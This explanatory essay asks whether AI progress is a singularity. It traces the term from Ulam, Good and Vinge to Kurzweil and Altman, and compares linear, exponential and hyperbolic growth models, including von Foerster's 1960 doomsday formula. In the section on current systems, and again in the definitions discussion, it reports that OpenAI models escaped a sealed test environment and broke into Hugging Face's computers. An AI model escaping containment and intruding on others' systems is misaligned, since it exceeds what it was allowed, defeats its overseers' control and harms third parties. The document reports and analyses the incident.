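# Is AI progress a singularity? Accelerating change, and wonders that become routine

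## What a technological singularity is and why AI progress is called one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so dependent on superhuman minds, that ordinary expectations about the future fail. For decades the idea was discussed mostly by mathematicians, futurists and science fiction writers. More recently, the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have begun to use the word for what their own products are doing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." In business, table stakes are what a firm must have just to compete.

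The line closes a paragraph about how quickly people get used to AI. People amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph soon want to know when it will write a beautiful novel. Once it can make a medical diagnosis, they grow impatient for the cure, and once it can write a small computer program, they ask when it will create a whole company. The essay's tone is calm. Altman wrote that the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, had started, and that life so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

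Others in the industry have since made similar claims, less calmly. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that they were running the firm on that basis, though they granted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Altman has described the singularity as past, present and still to come within eighteen months. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that humanity was already past the "event horizon". On a podcast in July 2026, he said "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By December he was saying "on the eve of the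 singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). With usage this inconsistent, the term needs a clearer definition before anyone can test whether a singularity has begun.

### The systems in question

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These numbers are set during training, when a computer runs the model on an enormous body of data (text, for a language model) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and developers pay for the chips and electricity to do it. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Riemer and Peter (2026) emphasise in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a model therefore learns nothing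 lasting while people use it, and that a smarter one requires another training run.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier labs are the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An AI agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

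As of December 2026, frontier models write software better than the vast majority of professional engineers, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 477*. They also do original mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had generated on more than 370 open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, noted that the proof competed for headlines with several other AI results that week. Biologists use AI to design viruses and find drug candidates. Developers' control over models has lagged behind the models' abilities. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

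### From an obituary to a bestseller

This use of the word began in an obituary. John von Neumann, a founder of both computer design and game theory, died in February 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The idea takes up one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's talk with friends, and the passage doesn't mention anyone building a thinking machine. The sentence comes straight after another of his worries, that humanity might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things.

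In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x has no value at zero and grows without limit as x approaches zero. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves more erratically and does not consistently grow. Ulam did not say whether he or von Neumann meant "essential" in this technical sense.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself, and Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the result. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. He declined to speculate about how later machines would work, asking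 "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, joined the two lines of thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It describes the singularity as the moment when "our models must be discarded" because a different reality has taken over. Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered minds greater than human essential to the singularity, and thought that without them there would only be a glut of new technology that nobody properly absorbed. He expected such minds within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see them before 2005 or after 2030. He thought they might come from AI, but also from large networks that "wake up", from people and computers linked so closely that the pair counted as superhuman,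 or from biologists improving the brain.

Vinge also listed symptoms by which people might recognise that the singularity was approaching. One of them, that even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace, anticipates Altman by 32 years. When Vinge began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 it took more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He associated this fading of wonder with the approach, but he expected the arrival itself to be far from routine. It would be faster than any earlier technical revolution and quite possibly surprise the researchers who triggered it, and the human era would be over perhaps a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

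Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a wide audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break, in contrast to Altman's gradual version, but this probably overstates the difference. Kurzweil got his dates by extending smooth curves of technological progress, which is close to what Altman does, and a smooth curve that rises steeply enough will look like a break to anyone looking ahead.

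### Four senses of one word

By 2007 the term "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, found it annoying. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he sorted the meanings into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones (growth at a constant percentage rate), so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by better brains will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter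 mind will do without being that smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, which follows Good, holds that smarter minds are better at making smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium, until superintelligence appears.

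Yudkowsky's point was that the core claims support one another while the strong ones collide. His example was someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in order to say what 2099 will be like. That forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon, which forbids forecasts about such a world, and it also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, under which the old doubling time would no longer hold. (He credited Vinge with coining the word. Ulam had it in print 35 years before Vinge's paper.)

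His list leaves out the sense closest to the mathematical one, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does that, but growth can if its percentage rate rises with size, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

For each sense of "singularity", it is easy to imagine a world that fits only that sense. In one such world, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years for a century, human engineers do all the designing, and anyone can predict the next decade's chips by extending a line on a chart. Change there keeps getting faster, but no curve reaches infinity, no machine improves itself, and people can still foresee what is coming.

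A hypothetical farming society illustrates the infinite curve. More people have more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people, so the population doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. No machine designs anything, people don't become more intelligent, and a forecaster could draw the curve in advance, at least until the land ran out. Change does keep accelerating, because a curve cannot reach infinity in a finite time without speeding up.

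An intelligence explosion could happen inside one building without making change elsewhere faster or harder to predict. Suppose each AI designs a better one for a few months, until the latest version far surpasses any mathematician and improvement levels off for lack of chips. If its owners use it only to prove theorems, factories, hospitals and elections carry on at their old pace, and forecasts about them are as accurate as before. Prediction could also fail without an intelligence explosion or accelerating technology. Engineers working at their usual speed might build a single superintelligence that cannot improve itself, and a government might let it set policy. Citizens could not foresee its decisions, much as a weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves.

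The people who announced the singularity in 2026 mostly meant different things by it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI has begun to speed up science beyond the pace humans can easily keep up with. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) describes the milestone as AI that can improve itself. Stripe's founders were referring to business figures. From January 2026, new sign-ups ran 50% above the year before, incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled, and the median new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These figures are consistent with accelerating change, but a one-year jump could also be a single step up, and the figures are not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

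Much of the disagreement over the Hugging Face break-in was also about definitions. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, accepted that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity, but he also required AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and saw neither. Riemer and Peter require that the system repeatedly improve itself and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence, and they argue that current AI meets neither condition. A running model's parameters are frozen, and where AI does help with training data or code, humans start the process. This is a good argument that current models do not rewrite themselves during a task. It is weaker against Good's idea of a machine that designs a different, better machine, because frozen parameters do not stop a model from doing research on its successor. The objection that humans start and direct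 the work still applies, but how much it matters depends on how much of the work they still do.

They also argue that "exceeds" only makes sense if humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. A model can outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and still have no body, no needs and no stake in anything. This is a problem for any definition that ranks minds as wholes. It isn't a problem for Clark's, because the speed of science can be measured even if no one can say which mind is more intelligent.

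### The claims inside Altman's essay

Altman is an interested party. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* observed soon after *The Gentle Singularity* appeared that it was a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform, and the essay's title is already part of the persuasion. The essay also conflates at least five claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

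Altman opens by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Faster measured AI progress would support the claim of a takeoff if researchers could trace the acceleration to work that AI itself had done. Progress at an unchanged rate, or acceleration that came entirely from bigger budgets for chips, would count against it. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which nothing returns, and Altman seems to mean a similar point of no return. He can hardly mean Yudkowsky's limit to prediction, because a few paragraphs later he predicts systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. A lasting technical plateau or a lasting ban would refute the claim that we have passed a point of no return. Vinge described a possible plateau in which hardware performance levels off because nobody can automate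 the design work needed to keep improving it.

Altman also claims that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Steady percentage growth on a scale that keeps its meaning over the years would support this, but a sudden jump or a shift to a higher growth rate would not. The claim fits poorly with the previous one, because an exponential curve has the same shape at every point and so nothing on it marks the start of a takeoff. Elsewhere in the essay, Altman imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month, and says that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different", whereas on one smooth exponential the percentage rate would stay the same.

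That speed-up would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Altman claims only a "larval version" of this, in which AI tools help researchers find the insights that go into better AI. He distinguishes it from a system that updates its own code unaided, though the word "larval" implies that today's version will develop further. His evidence is that scientists report being two or three times more productive. Measuring the output of researchers with and without AI would give better evidence, especially if the advantage grew with each generation of models. His claim would be weaker if the gains were mainly in the researchers' own estimates, or if time spent waiting for chips and experiments cancelled them out. Showing that a feedback loop exists is not enough, since engineers have used computers to design better computers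 for decades.

Altman mentions other feedback loops, in which revenue pays for more data centres and robots build more robots. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes such loops by how long each cycle takes. The software loop is the fastest, because the only delay is training a new model, and the chip production loop is the slowest, because it requires new factories. A software loop could therefore be running well before robots are building robots, and evidence about one loop may not apply to another.

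The sentence about wonders makes a psychological claim and an economic one. Evidence for the psychological claim would be the same people growing less impressed by an ability as they keep using it. Altman's own examples show people's expectations moving on to the next thing, which is slightly different, because a person can want AI to write a novel while still marvelling that it can write a paragraph. Falling interest would prove little if people had simply found a tool disappointing. The economic claim requires that most competitors have an ability, that it earns them no premium, and that those without it drop out. It fails if a few firms keep the ability to themselves and continue to profit from it. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, banks must have software that detects card fraud, though hardly any customer ever marvelled at it, and a toy that turns photographs into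 cartoons can go from astonishing to dull without becoming a requirement for anyone.

Altman's last claim, which makes the singularity a gentle one, is that people can adapt to almost anything and that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". He points to the way people found new jobs after the industrial revolution. His claim would be supported if displaced workers found comparable work before the next wave reached them and institutions revised their rules in time, and weakened if losses outlasted the people who suffered them or changes came faster than anyone could retrain. Adaptability also does not help if people lose control of the systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is for everything not to be fine. Altman does make the good outcome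 conditional on first solving the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and he lists this as work still to do.

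## Steady growth, accelerating growth and growth that reaches infinity

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A tree trunk that thickens by a centimetre a year needs ten years to go from 10 centimetres to 20 and another twenty to reach 40, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so money at 7% interest doubles in about ten years whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a hundred million. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, and growth of this kind can reach infinity.

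One equation covers all three:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it is growing at that moment, k is a positive constant, and a measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^a. If a is −1, dx/dt is just k and the growth is linear. If a is 0, the percentage rate is k for ever, and the solution is the exponential x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size. An exponential eventually passes any number, but on every date it is still finite. If a is above 0, the solution is

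x = [a·k·(T − t)]^(−1/a), with T = 1/(a·k·x₀^a)

As the time t approaches T, the bracket shrinks towards zero, so its negative power grows without limit. At T, x has no finite value. This happens for any a above 0, and a small a only makes T later.

On such a curve, each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−a) of the time that remains before the curve reaches infinity. When a is 1, that fraction is half. So if the first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25, and the curve reaches infinity after 20 years. The growth rate starts at 5% a year and rises to 10% by year 10 and 20% by year 15. Here is that curve beside a linear and an exponential one that also double in the first 10 years.

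| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

For the first ten years, the hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves. A short run of data can't distinguish them, especially if the data are noisy. Telling them apart requires data covering several doublings and a check on whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

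### An exponential has no knee

The scale of an ordinary chart makes exponential growth look flat for a long time and then bend sharply upwards. If something doubles every ten years, its value at any date is thirty-two times what it was fifty years earlier, and it will grow thirty-two-fold again over the next fifty. Someone plotting it in 1900 and someone plotting it in 2000 would draw the same curve with different numbers on the vertical axis, and each would see a flat past and a bend near the present day. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by ten, the curve is a straight line.

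Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that information technology was starting to reach the "knee of the curve", which he defined as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But when a trend becomes noticeable depends on who is looking and what they care about.

Altman describes progress as vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is all one smooth curve, and this is correct about exponentials. But it is correct at every date, so an engineer could have written it in 1925, and we can't learn anything about 2025 from it.

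Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, based an objection on the same property in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of his online book *The Technium*. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had charted progress in 1800, the chart would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn in 3006 will put it just after 3006. The curve is always nearly vertical at its end, wherever that is, so Kelly called the singularity a phantom that moves with the observer.

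Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded the mathematics but denied that it mattered. He said he had always meant a horizon that is hard to see past, not a point of infinity. In his example, when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed a curve of the same shape but changed the world. This is a fair answer, because a smooth exponential can cross a threshold that matters, such as the number of people who might want a computer. However, the curve alone doesn't determine that threshold or the date of any singularity that depends on it.

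Neither Altman's remark nor Kelly's objection applies to a hyperbola. On the curve in the table, an observer in year 0 who looks ten years ahead sees a doubling. An observer in year 10 who does the same sees no value, because the curve is smooth until year 20 and ends there. Either observer can work out where on the curve they are. For example, if a is 1 and the last two doublings took 10 years and 5 years, the singularity is 5 years away. It isn't always near, since the time left falls from twenty years in year 0 to one year in year 19.

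### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbola in the study of population comes from *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science* by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). They calculated that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, three weeks ago, if it went on growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

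They started from the usual assumption in biology, that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, compete for food and level off. But flies cannot talk. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, the authors argued, until the whole population plays as one player against nature. More members might then make the coalition more effective, and growth per head would rise with numbers. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted best:

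N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until about the end of 2026. In the notation above, a is about 1.01, so each doubling of the population takes almost exactly half the remaining time. The formula's typical error was about 7% over nineteen centuries that included several technological revolutions. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

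The fitted date was 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The table compares the formula's results for the start of four years with rounded figures for the real population. The last population figure, about 8.3 billion, appears in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

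| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2016 | 10.87 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula predicted world population very well, and where it erred, the actual population was unexpectedly higher. In 1987, *Science* published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1990s. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern, has it falling behind from about 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, still had it ahead in 1994.

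The growth rate had shown the failure much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that actual growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implied growth of 1.7% in 1968, 2.7% in 1990 and 9% in 2016. Acceleration had therefore ended within eight years of the paper, but the totals seemed to confirm the formula for another quarter of a century, because the unusually fast growth of the 1960s had built up a lead that took time to use up. When a hyperbola is checked against new data, the growth rate is therefore a better first test than the level.

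Growth slowed because women had fewer children. Cohen complained that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by discussing this. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for people, to hold the population at a fixed level. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 value.

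Readers still disagree about how much of this the authors believed. They ran their formula backwards and dated "Adam", when the population was one, to 200 billion years ago, which is several times any estimate of the universe's age. They mentioned space travel as a remedy but regretted that emigrants could have no re-entry permit. In their most quoted line, they assured pessimists that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve, because "They will be squeezed to death."

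MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that an earlier draft of the article had people choking. He also found that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, fell for a joke of the kind he was making. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply and learned only at the last minute that the letter was in jest. Yet when a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him in earnest about women forced to bear children they did not want, he answered that he agreed with everything she said. MacEachern doesn't think the archive settles what von Foerster intended.

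For the anniversary, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, by the economist Javier Birchenall in *Science*, also reviewed the model's successes and its eventual failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that this took a tongue-in-cheek paper at face value. Luis Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and he reports that it was meant to show that forecasts from past data fail in systems that adapt, and to urge people to act before they reached the planet's limits. The "if" in the paper's subtitle supports this reading. But von Foerster and his coauthors also defended the fit in earnest, and wrote of "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They seem to have been serious about the curve up to 1960 and the need to depart from it, but not at all about the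 doomsday date.

### Is economic history hyperbolic?

Population may have stopped following the hyperbolic curve while technology and output continued to follow it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth, the same loop between people and ideas as in the hypothetical farming society. The loop is powerful because everyone can use a new idea at once, unlike a plough. It lasts only as long as extra food leads to extra children. Kremer compared this mechanism with population estimates going back to a million years BC and found that growth rates were roughly proportional to population, which is the case a = 1.

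Output seems to follow a similar pattern. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, reaching 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the next took even longer.

Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention early on would change everything that followed. He thought the shocks might make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but the model still made it almost certain. Starting from the 2019 economy, he calculated a median date of 2047 for infinity, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side. He put the chance that output never explodes at 1 in 10^69, but this number assumes the equation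 is right, and it is better evidence of how rigid the equation is than of what will happen. A later version of the study, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has the same median year.

He takes the curve seriously because ordinary growth theory produces it. Suppose an economy makes one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If it reinvests enough to double the first three, output doubles. If it doubles technology as well, output quadruples. The next round of investment is four times as large, so every input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The standard models of the 1950s avoided this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how much anyone spends on research. Once technology depends on investment, as it obviously does to some extent, steady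 growth becomes a special case that needs explaining.

Roodman reports that his model fits some periods poorly. When he gave it only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was near the top 5% of its predicted range, and growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also far above its predictions. Since 1990, growth has been well below them. The model also does badly on the growth-rate check that would have exposed the population formula's failure. Roodman's simpler curve, without the shocks, implies growth of over 6% a year in 2019 and about 8.5% in 2026. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

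Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that history looks more like a series of exponentials, each replacing a slower one. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used three to describe two million years of world output. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 among farmers, and every 6.3 under industry once it fully dominates. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, the exponential model had more than twice as many adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. The actual doubling time was then about 15 years rather than 6.3, which Hanson explained by saying that the world was only partway through a slow transition. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

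Growth that speeds up in steps can also reach infinity in a finite time, as a smooth hyperbola does. Hanson calculated that if the next step sped up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output would double every week or two. Roodman, commenting on a post by Ben Garfinkel, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to the steps after that. A growth mode that doubles output every week could run through its allotted doublings within months and give way to another that is a hundred times faster. If the steps keep getting shorter in proportion, the total time for all the remaining ones is finite.

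*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough attack on the evidence. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, and found that it was, if anything, weak evidence against a hyperbola. He accepted that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off change from slow to fast growth would fit the data at least as well. This makes it much less remarkable to claim, as Slate Star Codex's *1960* does, that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinity for around the early 21st century. Such an economist would have had no figures for world output, and there are still no good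 ones for that period.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on Garfinkel's draft, agreed that the old data were unreliable. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would be enough to change the conclusion about growth before and after it, and the real error could easily be larger. But Christiano thought that people should return to their starting assumptions once the bad evidence was removed, and that gradual acceleration was the simpler assumption. The reliable figures, those since 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a few periods of steady exponential growth fit badly. Roodman added in a comment that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether a equals 1, although any a above 0 leads to infinity. His own estimate for world output is about 0.55. With that value, each doubling takes about a third of the time left, so growth accelerates more slowly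 than when a equals 1 but still reaches infinity in a finite time.

The evidence for hyperbolic growth is fair for 1500 to about 1970 and poor before that, and the evidence after 1970 is against it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation that fits both the acceleration and its end. For most of history, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer families began having fewer children, more output no longer led to more people. Output per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. The question behind the intelligence explosion argument is whether AI could stand in for the missing people and restore the feedback loop.

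### Kurzweil's law and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil's version of long-run history covers far more than economics. His law of accelerating returns says that evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. Some of his evidence consists of measurements, such as the computing power a dollar buys. The rest is a chart of milestones, from the first life through language and agriculture to the computer. It plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened, and the points fall close to a straight line.

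Critics have long accused Kurzweil of choosing milestones to fit the trend, but the chart could be biased even if he chose them in good faith. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a list might give the telephone, the computer and the web an entry each but cover some hundred thousand years of stone tools in one. Suppose a compiler picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 years ago and so on. The gaps between events shrink towards the present, and the chart shows a straight line even if nothing has accelerated. Kurzweil's book also plots fifteen lists of key events drawn up by other people, with similar results. This suggests he didn't produce the trend by cherry-picking events himself, but the other compilers were also looking back from the present, so their lists could have the same bias.

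Kelly noticed that the chart also stops about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that it put the singularity at today's date. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right, because the horizontal axis counts years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which places the present infinitely far to the right. For the same reason, the chart can't be used to date anything in the future. Von Foerster and Roodman used the same sort of axis, but they estimated the date from which to count by fitting it to the data. Kurzweil says that his graphs show only that change has accelerated, but the choice of milestones puts that acceleration in doubt. His measured trends are better evidence, and he says they are exponential.

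Kurzweil's statements about speed need the same care. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes him to mean that progress will double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on, and finds the result absurd. If those are doublings and each takes half as long as the last, progress does become infinite after 28 years. But "progress is speeding up" can also describe a plain exponential, which never becomes infinite, even though each equal amount of progress takes less time than the one before. Something that doubles every ten years takes ten years to get from 1 to 2, about six from 2 to 3 and about four from 3 to 4.

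### What a predicted infinity means

No population or economy can be infinite, so every hyperbola fitted to the real world will fail before the date when it reaches infinity. The model is still worth keeping, because the 1960 formula was more accurate about 1990 than most thirty-year forecasts are. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to population and stock prices. They interpreted a predicted infinity as a sign of an approaching change of regime, as when water is about to boil. Population growth did change regime, but the change began in the 1960s, some sixty years before the predicted date. The date of the infinity is therefore an outer limit for the change and a poor guide to when it will come.

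Roodman lists several things that could stop a runaway economy. New inventions take time to spread, and even a short delay is enough to keep output finite, though still enormous. People may change their behaviour, as parents did when they began having smaller families, which slowed population growth so gradually that hardly anyone noticed for decades. Resources may also run out, which could end growth much more abruptly. When Roodman added to his model a stock of natural resources that growth uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed.

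The timing of the break matters just as much. If the hyperbola in the first table breaks in year 10, the quantity has by then doubled and is growing at a rate some national economies have managed. If it breaks in year 19, the quantity has by then grown twentyfold and is on course to double again in six months. Neither curve reaches infinity, and the two are identical for the first ten years. It is similarly uncertain when the hyperbola that the research group Epoch AI has fitted to AI benchmark scores will break. A useful estimate of when such a curve will break requires knowing what drives the growth and what that process will run short of.

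## The argument that AI could set off an intelligence explosion

Population growth stopped accelerating once extra food no longer led to extra children. If AI could do research, the loop between researchers and ideas could start again without any children, because a company can add researchers by running more copies of a program. I. J. Good's argument of 1965 reduces to three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at designing machines, as at all other intellectual work.
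2. It could therefore design better machines than humans can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's models. But his argument has two gaps. A machine that outdoes every human designer might still be unable to design anything better than itself, and even if it can, each improvement might be smaller than the last.

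In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) closed the first gap in the argument. A machine designed by humans is no better than the best machine humans can design. If that machine surpasses all humans at design, it can improve on the best human design, so it can also design a machine better than itself.

The other gap, which is harder to close, is that a system could keep improving itself forever without its intelligence passing a fixed limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) described a system that gains half of its original intelligence, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. It can make infinitely many improvements without ever doubling its intelligence.

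### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. It has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

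"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no defeater intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers didn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion trivial.

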